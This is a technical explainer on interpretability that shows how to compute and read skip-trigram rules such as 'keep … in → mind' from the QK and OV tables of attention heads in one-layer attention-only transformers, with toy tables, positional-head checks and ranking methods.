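# Reading Skip-Trigram Tables from the Heads of One-Layer Attention-Only Transformers

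## The model and the rules it can store

A one-layer attention-only transformer is a small language model. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a language model as a machine learning model that assigns a probability to each possible next word, and describes the transformer as the standard architecture for building large ones. Large transformers have many layers, such as the 96 in GPT-3. The model here has only one, and that layer lacks a component that normally holds most of a transformer's parameters. This makes the model simple enough that anyone with the trained weights can multiply them out into tables over the vocabulary and read rules from the tables. A typical rule is "if *keep* occurred earlier and the current word is *in*, make *mind* more likely".

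Rules of this kind are called skip-trigrams. The name and the method come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues), which Anthropic published in December 2021.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens beforehand. It usually attaches a space to the word that follows, so the same word can be split differently when no space precedes it. For example, " Ralph" with its space is a single token, but "Ralph" straight after an opening quotation mark becomes two, "R" and "alph". Whole words make easier examples, but trained models also learn many rules about fragments.

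The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a matrix called the embedding, $W_E$, which has one column per token. In most of the 2021 models the vector has 768 entries. At the other end sits a second matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, with one row per token. The dot product of a row with the model's final vector is the logit of that row's token, meaning its score as a candidate for the next position. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

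$$p(c) = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

where $\ell_c$ is the logit of token $c$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits count. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, whereas adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's probability, relative to every other token's, by $e$, or about 2.7. This matters for reading the rules later on. A rule that raises the logit of *mind* makes *mind* more likely than it was, and it may still be very unlikely.

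The residual stream, which connects the embedding to the unembedding, is a running sum with one vector for each position in the text. Each vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. With a single layer, the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of the attention heads. Because the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum, with one part from the embedding and one from each head.

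The embedding contributes to the logits through the direct path, which maps the current token straight to the logits by the matrix product $W_U W_E$. This path depends only on the current token, so it can represent only bigram statistics, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with heads, the direct path will not match the true bigram statistics exactly, because the heads account for some of them and the direct path represents the rest.

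A bigram is a pair of adjacent words, and a bigram model predicts the next word from the current one alone. The traditional way to build one is to count word pairs. In 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, Jurafsky and Martin count 2,533 occurrences of "i", 827 of them followed by "want", so they estimate the probability of "want" after "i" at 0.33. The direct path learns something similar during training.

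### What an attention head does

Everything else the model can do depends on its attention heads, because only they move information between positions. Most of the 2021 models have twelve heads. Each head has its own query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$) matrices. The first three reduce a 768-entry vector to 64 entries, and the output matrix expands 64 entries back to 768.

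Take the text "keep the deadline in", with the model about to predict what follows. The current token, *in*, is the destination token, the place from which the head looks back. Any token it might attend to is a source token. The head then goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the destination's vector by $W_Q$ to get a query, and each source's vector by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score for that pair of tokens. (Most implementations also divide the score by a constant, the square root of 64 in this case. The 2021 paper leaves this out of its equations.)
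2. It puts the scores for all positions up to and including the destination through a softmax. This yields the attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one. Later positions get no weight, since the model must not see the text it is predicting.
3. It multiplies each source's vector by $W_V$ to get a value, and averages the values using the attention weights.
4. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream at the destination.

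For example, suppose the attention scores from *in* are 3 for *keep*, 1 for *deadline*, and 0 for both *the* and *in* itself. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. If full attention to *keep* would add 2 to the logit of *mind*, then *keep* adds 0.81 × 2, or 1.62. This makes *mind* about five times as probable relative to any token whose logit doesn't change.

Steps 1 and 2 determine where the head attends, and steps 3 and 4 determine what effect an attended token has. The two pairs of steps use different matrices. Elhage and colleagues treat this separation as the main thing to understand about heads, and it is why each head yields two tables.

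The heads in a one-layer model read the residual stream before any head has written to it, so the vector at each position is just the embedding of the token there. The attention score between *in* and *keep* is therefore the same in every text, apart from the effect of position. In a deeper model, this holds only for the first layer. Heads in later layers read vectors that already contain other heads' output, so a table indexed by pairs of tokens cannot fully capture their scores.

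Heads in the same layer do not interact. This is not obvious from the way people usually write transformers down. The original description stacks the averaged values of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix, which looks like a step where the heads mix. But one can cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product turns into a sum:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

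Here $r^h$ is the averaged value of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ is that head's block. The stacked version and the sum give the same result, but the stacked version runs faster and the sum is easier to reason about. One can therefore study each head's contribution to the logits separately and add them afterwards.

### What the analysis leaves out

The biggest omission from the 2021 models is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), a bank of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. A standard transformer has one after each attention layer, and Elhage and colleagues put MLP layers at two thirds of its parameters. The team trained its models without them partly because attention heads raised problems that earlier work on image models had not dealt with, which was reason enough to isolate the heads. But the team had also had much less success in understanding MLP layers, and it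 calls this gap a major weakness of the work.

The remaining simplifications are less limiting and change only how the model is described. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its output. If the model's vectors have an extra entry that always equals one, the weights can produce the same constants, so the equations can omit separate bias terms.

Layer normalisation, which the trained models do use, is harder to handle. Before each reading of the residual stream, it subtracts the vector's mean, rescales the vector to a standard size, and applies learned weights and biases. Everything except the rescaling is a fixed operation that one can merge into the neighbouring matrices. The rescaling depends on the vector, but in a one-layer model the heads read only embeddings, so one can normalise every column of the embedding matrix once, in advance, as Elhage and colleagues did for their skip-trigrams.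 One cannot remove the normalisation before the unembedding this way, but it multiplies every contribution at a given position by the same factor, so it does not change their relative sizes.

The main equations also omit position. The 2021 models add a signal for each token's position only to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Position can therefore affect where a head attends, but not how a source token changes the logits once the head attends to it.

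### The skip-trigram

A skip-trigram, written "A … B → C", is a rule that changes the score of C as the next token when B is the current token and A occurred earlier. In "keep … in → mind", *keep* is the source token, *in* is the destination token and *mind* is the output token, the candidate whose logit changes. A can be anywhere before B within the model's context, which is 2,048 tokens long in the 2021 models. The rule does not depend on the tokens between A and B, so the same rule applies to "keep the deadline in" and "keep all of this in".

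A rule can raise or lower the logit of C. The size of the change is specific to each head, and another head may treat the same three tokens quite differently. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion possible triples, but a head's four matrices contain fewer than 200,000 weights in total. All of the head's rules come from these weights, so the head cannot store each rule individually or set its strength separately.

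An ordinary trigram is a run of three adjacent words, and a trigram model predicts the third from the first two. The sentence "keep the deadline in mind" contains the trigrams "keep the deadline", "the deadline in" and "deadline in mind". None of them links *keep* to *mind*, although *keep* is the useful clue. A bigram model does even worse because it predicts from *in* alone. The skip-trigrams available at the same point include "keep … in → mind", "the … in → mind" and "deadline … in → mind", and training can make the first strong and leave the other two near zero.

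The name "skip-trigram" can be confusing because "skip-gram" already had two meanings. In the older one, which comes from count-based language modelling, a skip-gram is an n-gram (a run of n words) that allows some words to be skipped. *A Closer Look at Skip-gram Modelling* (Guthrie, Allison and colleagues, 2006) tested skips of one to four words as a remedy for sparse data, since even an enormous body of text never contains all the word sequences that appear in new text. These skip-grams are fairly similar to skip-trigrams, but their gaps are short and their entries are counts from a corpus, whereas a head's entries are adjustments to a score.

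Elhage and colleagues took their inspiration from the other meaning of "skip-gram", which comes from Mikolov and colleagues' work on word embeddings, or representing words as vectors. The skip-gram model in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) takes one word and predicts the words around it, up to ten places before or after in the experiments. Each prediction involves only two words, whose order hardly matters, and the purpose of training on these predictions is to obtain good vectors. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), the follow-up paper, defines the score for a pair of words as the dot product of an "input" vector for one and an "output" vector for the other, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Skip-trigrams have little in common with this model beyond the skipping. The closest relative of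 its formula in a one-layer transformer is the direct path, which also multiplies an input vector by an output vector.

Even so, the term and the example are still in use. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) explains skip-trigrams with "keep … in mind" and credits the 2021 paper.

### Why study so small a model

The 2021 paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights what calculation it performs. Elhage and colleagues compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Their motive was safety. Users and developers keep discovering unexpected behaviour in large models, sometimes years after training, and understanding the mechanism might explain such problems or even help people anticipate them. Modern models were too big and complicated to start with, so the team began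 with the simplest transformers it could find, which had no attention layers, and then studied those with one and two.

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) illustrates a skip-trigram with the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor …". From the last word, *Doctor*, a head looks back for a common name and finds *Smith*. It then applies the association learned for *Smith* in training, much as a bigram model would, and here the associated word is *Smith* again. The skip-trigram is "Smith … Doctor → Smith". If an invented name such as "Gigamuru" replaces *Smith*, the prediction fails, though a person could make it easily, because the name never appeared in training and the model has stored no association for it. The rules are fixed once training ends, and the prompt only determines which of them apply.

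Elhage and colleagues concluded that the whole model is "an ensemble of a bigram model and several 'skip-trigram' models". The bigram model is the direct path, each head supplies a skip-trigram model, and "ensemble" means that their contributions to the logits add up. Other researchers later disputed how literally to take this description, since the softmax inside a head makes the effect of one source token depend on which others are present.

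## Computing the two tables from a head's weights

If we ignore layer normalisation for now, the softmax inside each head is the only step in a one-layer attention-only model that isn't matrix arithmetic. We can therefore do most of the multiplication before running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because it rewrites the model as a sum with one term for each path from a token to the logits.

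### The expansion

Write the token at position $i$ as a vector $t_i$ with 50,000 entries, all zero except for a 1 in that token's place. Multiplying $t_i$ by $W_E$ picks out the token's embedding, so the residual stream at position $i$ starts as $W_E t_i$. Each head then adds its weighted average of values, multiplied by its output matrix. If $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives from destination position $i$ to source position $j$, the stream ends up as

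$$x_i = W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

The logits are $W_U x_i$. Multiplying each term by $W_U$ gives

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \left(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\right) t_j$$

The term before the sum is the direct path. Inside the sum, the bracket contains only weights, so it is the same for every text. The text enters through the tokens and through the attention weights, which come from the attention scores. The score is the dot product of the query $W_Q W_E t_i$ and the key $W_K W_E t_j$:

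$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E\right) t_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The bracketed expression is again a fixed matrix. This matrix and the earlier one are the head's two tables, which "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) calls the expanded OV and QK circuits. Each has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary.

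In the QK table, rows are destination tokens and columns are source tokens. The row for *in* lists its scores for every possible source, and the column for *keep* shows which destinations attend to *keep*. The formula for the OV table puts output tokens in rows and source tokens in columns. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) writes vectors as rows, which transposes the OV table, so each source has a row and each output has a column. This layout is easier to read because the row for *keep* lists how much *keep* would change each token's logit if it received all of the head's attention. With the OV table in this layout, a skip-trigram "A … B → C" uses row B, column A of the QK table and row A, column C of the OV table.

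### A head small enough to print

Suppose the vocabulary has only six tokens and a head has dimension 1, so that each query, key and value is a single number. The queries of *in* and *at* are 2, the key of *keep* is 2, and all other queries and keys are 0. Multiplying queries by keys gives the QK table:

| Destination ↓ / source → | keep | in | at | mind | bay | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
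| keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| at | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let the value of *keep* be 1 and all other values 0, and let the output weights turn a value of 1 into +3 for *mind* and +3 for *bay*. The OV table is then:

| Source ↓ / output → | keep | in | at | mind | bay | the |
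|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value of 3 with output weights of 1 would give the same table. Only the products affect the model's output, which is a good reason to read the tables rather than the separate weights.

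When the head runs on "keep the bay in", the scores from *in* are 4 for *keep* and 0 for the other three positions, so *keep* gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or 0.948. The head adds 0.948 × 3 = 2.84 to the logit of *mind*, which makes *mind* about 17 times as probable relative to a token whose logit doesn't change. It also adds 2.84 to the logit of *bay*, although "keep the bay in bay" is not idiomatic English.

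As with logits, only differences within a row of the QK table matter, so a head can still attend to a source whose entry is zero. The row for *the* contains only zeros, so in the text "keep the" each position gets half the attention, and the head adds 1.5 to the logit of *mind*.

A head can also attend to the destination token itself, so that token's own OV row can affect the output. Wong gives a toy head that stores facts about people, such as "Colin born_in Malaysia". Every entry in its QK table is 1, so attention is split evenly between the two tokens of a prompt. The OV row of *Colin* adds 4 to the logit of *Malaysia*, and the row of *born_in* adds 2 to the logit of *Singapore*. After "Colin born_in", the head adds half of each, so *Malaysia* gets 2 and *Singapore* gets 1. The row of *Astrid* is empty, so after "Astrid born_in" only the row of *born_in* contributes, and *Singapore* gets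 the highest logit. Heads in trained models can account for some of the bigram statistics in the same way, by attending to the destination token.

### Freezing the attention

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two tables separately, even though the head uses them together. They imagine running the model on a text, recording every attention weight, and then running it again with the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In the second run every $A^h_{ij}$ is a constant, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Each source contributes its OV row times a fixed number, and the contributions add up.

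A source token therefore has the same effect on the logits for any two destinations that give it the same attention weight. The destination affects only how much the OV row is scaled, so the row is meaningful by itself.

Freezing the attention weights does not predict the model's output after the text changes, because the real model would compute new weights. In "mind the bay in", the six-token head scores every source 0, so each position gets a weight of 0.25. If *keep* replaces *mind* and the weights stay frozen, the head adds 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to the logit of *mind*, whereas with recomputed weights it adds 2.84.

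### Storing and using full-size tables

With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. At four bytes per entry that is 10 gigabytes, and a layer of twelve heads has 24 such tables. The tables don't need to be stored in full. A head with 64-entry queries, keys and values passes everything through 64 numbers, so each table has rank at most 64, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same 64 or fewer patterns. In the six-token head the rank is 1, so every row of a table is a multiple of a single pattern.

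Elhage and colleagues recommend splitting the product at the bottleneck and keeping the two factors. For the OV table these are $W_U W_O$, which is 50,000 by 64, and $W_V W_E$, which is 64 by 50,000. Together they have 6.4 million entries, about 1/390 of the full table. Multiplying $W_U W_O$ by the 64 numbers for *keep* in $W_V W_E$ gives the OV effects of *keep* and takes 3.2 million multiplications. The QK table works the same way, with the queries of all tokens as one factor and the keys as the other. To search a whole table for large entries, one can compute a few hundred rows at a time, keeping the largest entries and discarding the rest.

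Some summary numbers do not require the full table either. If $A$ and $B$ are the two factors, $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues. $BA$ is only 64 by 64, so the trace and eigenvalues take little compute. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, generally differs between $AB$ and $BA$. The 2021 team's software treated the two norms as equal, which made the published diagram of interactions between heads in a two-layer model wrong. The correct shortcut is $\|AB\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(A^\top A\, B B^\top)$, which also needs only 64-by-64 matrices.

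### Scaling, biases and layer normalisation

The formulas so far leave out three details of real models.

Attention scores are divided by the square root of the head dimension, which is 8 for a 64-dimensional head. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the original transformer paper, introduced this division. It notes that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has a variance equal to the number of entries. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would leave the softmax with gradients too small for training. Omitting the division keeps the order of the sources within a row but badly distorts their weights. A score gap of 2 gives one source 7.4 times the weight of another, but without the division the gap would be 16 and the ratio almost nine million. The simplest remedy is to divide $W_Q$ by 8 once,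 before computing anything else.

Biases are easiest to handle by expanding the score. With a query bias $b_Q$ and a key bias $b_K$, and $e_i$ for the embedding at position $i$, it becomes

$$(W_Q e_i + b_Q)^\top (W_K e_j + b_K) = e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K e_j + b_Q^\top W_K e_j + (W_Q e_i + b_Q)^\top b_K$$

The last term is the same for every source, so it cancels in the softmax and one can drop the key bias. The middle term depends only on the source, so one should add it to every row of the QK table. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) points out that this term represents attention based on the key's content alone. Because the attention weights sum to one, a value bias passes through the average unchanged and becomes a constant addition to the logits in every text. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, 2023) checked this on RoBERTa-large, a much deeper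 model, by setting its biases to random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on a text-classification task stayed at 96.4% when they changed the key biases, but fell to 70.1% when they changed the query biases and 49.1% when they changed the value biases.

To account for layer normalisation, the QK and OV tables use the embedding matrix with its columns normalised in advance. The direct path needs the original $W_E$, because the residual stream carries the raw embedding forward and only the heads read the normalised version.

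The normalisation before the unembedding divides by a number that depends on the text, so the scale of OV entries varies from position to position. Recording that number during the run and dividing by it gives what a head added to a logit in a given text. Removing the head would not change the logit by exactly this amount, because it would also change the number. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer model. Estimates based on the recorded number differed from the effect of subtracting a head's output by about 49% of the average effect. The error vanished in a version of the model that they had retrained to use a constant instead. The error may be larger or smaller in a one-layer model, where the same comparison is easy to run.

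### How position enters the scores

In the 2021 models, position reaches only the queries and keys, an arrangement that *Shortformer* (2020) introduced under the name position-infused attention. With $p_i$ for the vector that the model adds at position $i$, $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, and $e_i$ now standing for the normalised embedding, the score has four parts:

$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

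The QK table holds only the first of these. The two mixed terms allow the head to attend more to certain positions from a given token, or to certain tokens from a given position. The last term depends only on the positions. *Momentum Attention* (2026) gives the same breakdown and identifies this term as the only one that encodes relative position. For a context of 2,048 tokens, the last term is a table of about 4 million entries, small enough to compute in full.

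Many other transformers, including the original one, add position vectors to the embeddings at the start. Position then affects the values too, so the OV side needs an extra table from positions to logits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer, one-head models of this kind to output the largest of four numbers. They added the average position vector to every token embedding, so that the token tables included the average effect of position and the position tables contained only the deviations from it. The deviations in the scores averaged 0.31, whereas raising a source number by one raised its score by 1.24. When they set the position part of the scores to zero, accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The order of the numbers is irrelevant to this task, so position probably matters more in a language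 model.

In fact, Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models tend to have a few heads that attend mainly by relative position. One of them attends to either the current token or the previous one. It is not obvious how a head can do this when the model only tells it absolute positions, such as 317 and 316. The explanation depends on the position vectors being sinusoidal. Their entries come in pairs, $\sin \omega i$ and $\cos \omega i$, with a different frequency $\omega$ for each pair. By the angle-sum identities, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also uses for this purpose,

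$$\begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega(i-\delta) \\ \cos \omega(i-\delta) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega\delta & -\sin \omega\delta \\ \sin \omega\delta & \cos \omega\delta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega i \\ \cos \omega i \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the right is a rotation, and it depends on the offset $\delta$ but not on the position $i$. A single fixed matrix therefore converts the vector for any position into the vector for the position $\delta$ places earlier. If $M$ contains the transpose of this rotation for each pair, the position-position term becomes the dot product of $p_{i-\delta}$ and $p_j$, which is

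$$\sum_\omega \cos \omega(i - \delta - j)$$

This is largest when $j = i - \delta$. The head attends to the previous token when $\delta = 1$ and to the current token when $\delta = 0$. Setting $\delta = 1/2$ would favour the two tokens equally.

A head needs more than one frequency to single out the target position. With $\omega = 1$ and weights that multiply the cosine by 10, a source one place away from the target scores 4.6 less than the target and gets about a hundredth of its attention weight. But the wave repeats roughly every 6.3 positions, so a source six places away scores only 0.4 less and gets two thirds of the target's attention weight. Adding waves of other lengths breaks these near-ties.

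Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoidal position vectors because they expected these to make attention by relative position easy to learn. Models that learn their position vectors can arrive at something similar. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes a helical structure in GPT-2's. Newer models often use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle proportional to position. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) shows how one such layer can attend to the token at a given offset. Before rotation, all the keys point in the same direction, and each query points in a direction that rotation will line up with a key only at the required distance.

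### Spotting a positional head

The QK table of a positional head can look normal, with large and small entries from which one can read rules, but the position terms may outweigh all of these entries. So it is worth checking the size of each head's position terms before trusting its token table.

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define a head as acting positionally on a text if rearranging the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if each token's score moves with the token. They prove that a head can do both only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. Real heads are rarely purely positional or purely symbolic, so they swap blocks of tokens and measure how far the attention stays in place or follows the tokens.

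A quicker check is to feed the model random tokens and average the attention weights by offset. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* does this for a two-layer attention-only model, averaging over 500 batches. Random tokens are better than ordinary text because, in ordinary text, a head that attends from *Obama* to *Barack* because of the tokens themselves would appear to be attending to the previous position. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, counts a head as positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. The same threshold could be used here, but it would miss a head that divides its attention between the current and previous tokens, so it is better to look at the average for every offset.

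Another option is to remove the differences between tokens. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads to identify which of two names a sequence had not repeated. When every name had the same averaged embedding, the first head's attention pattern looked the same as before, so that head was positional. The second head had attended to both the unrepeated name and a fixed position, but with identical name embeddings it attended mainly to the position, so it had been using both token and positional information.

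One can also compare the terms directly from the weights by computing, for a sample of destinations, how much the position-position term varies across sources and how much the row of the QK table varies. If the position-position term varies by 10 and the token scores by 1, the token table is little help in predicting where the head attends.

The OV table of such a head is still usable but has to be read differently, at least in models like those of 2021, where the values contain no positional information. For a previous-token head, the row for token A shows which next tokens become more likely when A is immediately before the current token, almost regardless of what the current token is. For a current-token head, the OV table acts as a correction to the direct path, and one can add the two.

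## Turning the tables into a ranked list of rules

A head has 125 trillion possible skip-trigrams, and most of them barely affect the model's output, so a reader has to decide which ones to look at first. Large entries in the two tables are an unreliable guide, because a large entry can belong to a rule that has almost no effect on the output.

### Where to start the search

Elhage and colleagues searched one source token at a time. With *keep* as the source, the procedure goes as follows:

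1. In the QK table, go down the column for *keep* and list the destinations with the highest entries, such as *in* and *at*.
2. In the OV table, go along the row for *keep* and list the outputs with the highest entries, such as *mind* and *bay*.
3. Pair every destination with every output.

The source token is a convenient place to start because it is the only one of the three that appears in both tables. Pairing every entry in one list of ten with every entry in the other gives a hundred rules. This pairing is mechanical, so "keep … in → bay" can rank as high as "keep … in → mind".

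Someone still has to choose which of the 50,000 source tokens to list. For its longer published lists, the 2021 team used a formula that Schoeninger (2023) quotes in notes for a reading group. The formula multiplies a source token's largest QK entry by its largest OV entry and by the token's probability raised to the power 0.1. The last factor favours common tokens only slightly. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, this lowers its score by a factor of only 2.5.

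To find out why a model predicts a particular token, such as *mind*, it makes more sense to start from the output and look for the sources that raise that token, then for the destinations that attend to those sources. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of search for GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, using features instead of tokens. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors, found by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder, that is active only in certain contexts. For each output feature, they took the 100 source features that raised it most, and for each of these the 100 destination features with the highest attention scores, which gave them 10,000 pairs to rank. In the first layer, they could match input features to tokens and read the results as skip-trigrams. For example, one output feature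 is active mainly when the current token is *then* and *If* occurred earlier.

Friedman and colleagues ranked the pairs in two ways. The first multiplies each pair's attention score by its effect on the output, which requires only the weights. The second measures, on a small set of texts, how sensitive the output is to each pair's attention score. The second ranking needed fewer rules to catch most of the cases in which a feature was active, but produced more false alarms.

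One can also score all the triples jointly, for example by multiplying each triple's QK entry by its OV entry. If the entries are positive, a source's hundred best triples can only involve its hundred best destinations and hundred best outputs, so it is enough to keep two short lists per source and merge the results. Computing the entries takes about 320 billion multiplications per head, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Without the restriction to positive entries, a QK entry of −4 and an OV entry of −3 would score 12, even though the head hardly attends to such a source. The restriction also excludes rules that lower a logit, so those need a separate list.

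### Centring the entries

The 2021 procedure compares destinations by going down a column of the QK table, but entries in the same column are not really comparable. Only differences within a row affect the attention weights, so training does not push a row's overall level toward any particular value, and the level can differ between rows.

Suppose the row for *in* contains 4 for *keep* and 0 for every other source, while the row for *of* contains 6 for every source. In the column for *keep*, *of* ranks above *in*, even though *of* divides its attention equally among all sources and only *in* attends more to *keep* than to the others. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say there is no clearly right way to normalise the entries.

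The usual remedy is to subtract each row's mean. With $s_{BA}$ for the score between destination B and source A, and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, the centred score is

$$\tilde{s}_{BA} = s_{BA} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{A'} s_{BA'}$$

This leaves *in* with an entry of almost exactly 4 for *keep* and *of* with an entry of 0. Subtracting the average key from every key has the same effect and doesn't require the full table.

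OV entries need centring for the same reason. If *keep* adds 3 to every logit, including that of *mind*, the probabilities don't change. Subtracting the mean of each source's row removes this shared part. Subtracting the average row of $W_U$ from every row of $W_U$ in advance has the same effect.

An OV entry can also be large for a reason unrelated to its source. If every source adds 2 to the logit of *the*, the head adds 2 to that logit in every text, because the attention weights sum to one. This is a constant bias, not a skip-trigram, and subtracting each output's mean over all sources removes it from the table. Doing the same to the columns of the QK table would be a mistake, because a source that scores highly with every destination does attract more attention.

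The choice of which tokens to average over is still arbitrary. Suppose *in* gives a score of 0 to common tokens and −2 to the rare tokens that make up most of the vocabulary. Subtracting the plain mean, which is close to −2, raises the entry for *keep* from 4 to almost 6. A mean weighted by how often each token occurs is close to 0, so subtracting it leaves the entry at about 4. The weighted version is more informative because in real text *keep* competes mostly with common tokens. Subtracting the logarithm of the weighted average of $e^s$ matches the softmax even more closely. For OV entries, one can likewise measure a logit change against the whole vocabulary or only against tokens that could plausibly come next. The choice matters only when comparing entries from different rows, because subtracting the same number from every entry in a row doesn't change the differences within it.

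### The effect of context length

How much attention a source gets depends on the number of other tokens as well as on its centred score. If a rule has a score of 4 and an OV entry of +3, and all $n$ other tokens score 0 and have no effect on the logits, then the source's attention weight is $e^4/(e^4+n)$ and the logit gain is three times that. The odds of the output token (the probability that it comes next divided by the probability that it doesn't) rise by a factor of $e^{\text{gain}}$. The last column of the table shows the gain for a second rule, with a score of 3 and an OV entry of +4.

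| Other tokens | Attention weight | Logit gain | Odds multiplied by | Gain for score 3, OV +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 2.58 | 13 | 2.76 |
| 99 | 0.36 | 1.07 | 2.9 | 0.67 |
| 2,047 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 |

The same two entries multiply the odds of the output by 13 in a ten-token text, by 2.9 in a hundred-token text, and by only 1.08 in a text that fills the 2,048-token context. The source token would need a score of 6.4 to keep its attention weight of 0.86 in the hundred-token text.

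The two rules in the table both have a product of 12, so they tie when ranked by QK entry times OV entry. But the rule with the larger OV entry has more effect in the short text, and the rule with the higher score has more effect in the longer ones. When no source dominates, the attention weight is roughly $e^s/n$, so the ranking depends on $e^s$ times the OV entry and is the same for any large $n$. When one source gets almost all the attention, only the OV entry matters. It therefore helps to rank the rules at two or three context lengths. These rankings are still only a guide, since real texts contain other sources with their own scores and effects.

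### Rare, correlated and redundant tokens

Some large entries belong to tokens that rarely appear in the training text. Training adjusts a token's embedding through the QK and OV tables only when the token appears in a text, so a very rare token's entries may mostly reflect the random starting values. The problem is worst for sources and destinations, because training slightly adjusts every token's unembedding at every position. The probability factor in the 2021 formula does little to exclude rare tokens because its exponent is only 0.1. A stricter approach is to drop tokens that occur fewer than, say, a hundred times in the training text.

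Tokens that tend to occur together cause a different problem, which Elhage and colleagues compare to reading the weights of a linear regression with correlated variables. Suppose *Barack* and *Obama* always appear together and get equal attention. A head that adds 4 to the logit of *president* for *Barack* and nothing for *Obama* behaves the same as one that adds 2 for each. Both versions fit the training data equally well, so a missing rule for *Obama* does not mean that the model ignores the name.

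An entry near zero can also mean that another head already implements the rule. If a second head attends to *keep* and raises the logit of *mind* by the right amount, the first head does not have to attend to *keep*. A ranked list for one head shows only what that head contributes, so a rule's absence from the list is weak evidence that the whole model lacks it.

### Interference weights

Other large entries involve tokens that are common enough but have no sensible connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, attribute entries like these to compression. A head passes 50,000 tokens through 64 numbers, so it can't give each token an independent direction, and changing one token's logit also changes the logits of others that point in a similar direction. If the 50,000 output directions were random, two of them would typically overlap by about an eighth,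 but the one closest to *mind* would overlap with it by almost half. Adding 3 to the logit of *mind* would then add about 1.4 to that of some unrelated token, which doesn't help the model and may hurt it.

The toy model of Olah and colleagues has no attention and no language. Its input is a list of 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and its task is to reproduce that list after squeezing it through 20 numbers:

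$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

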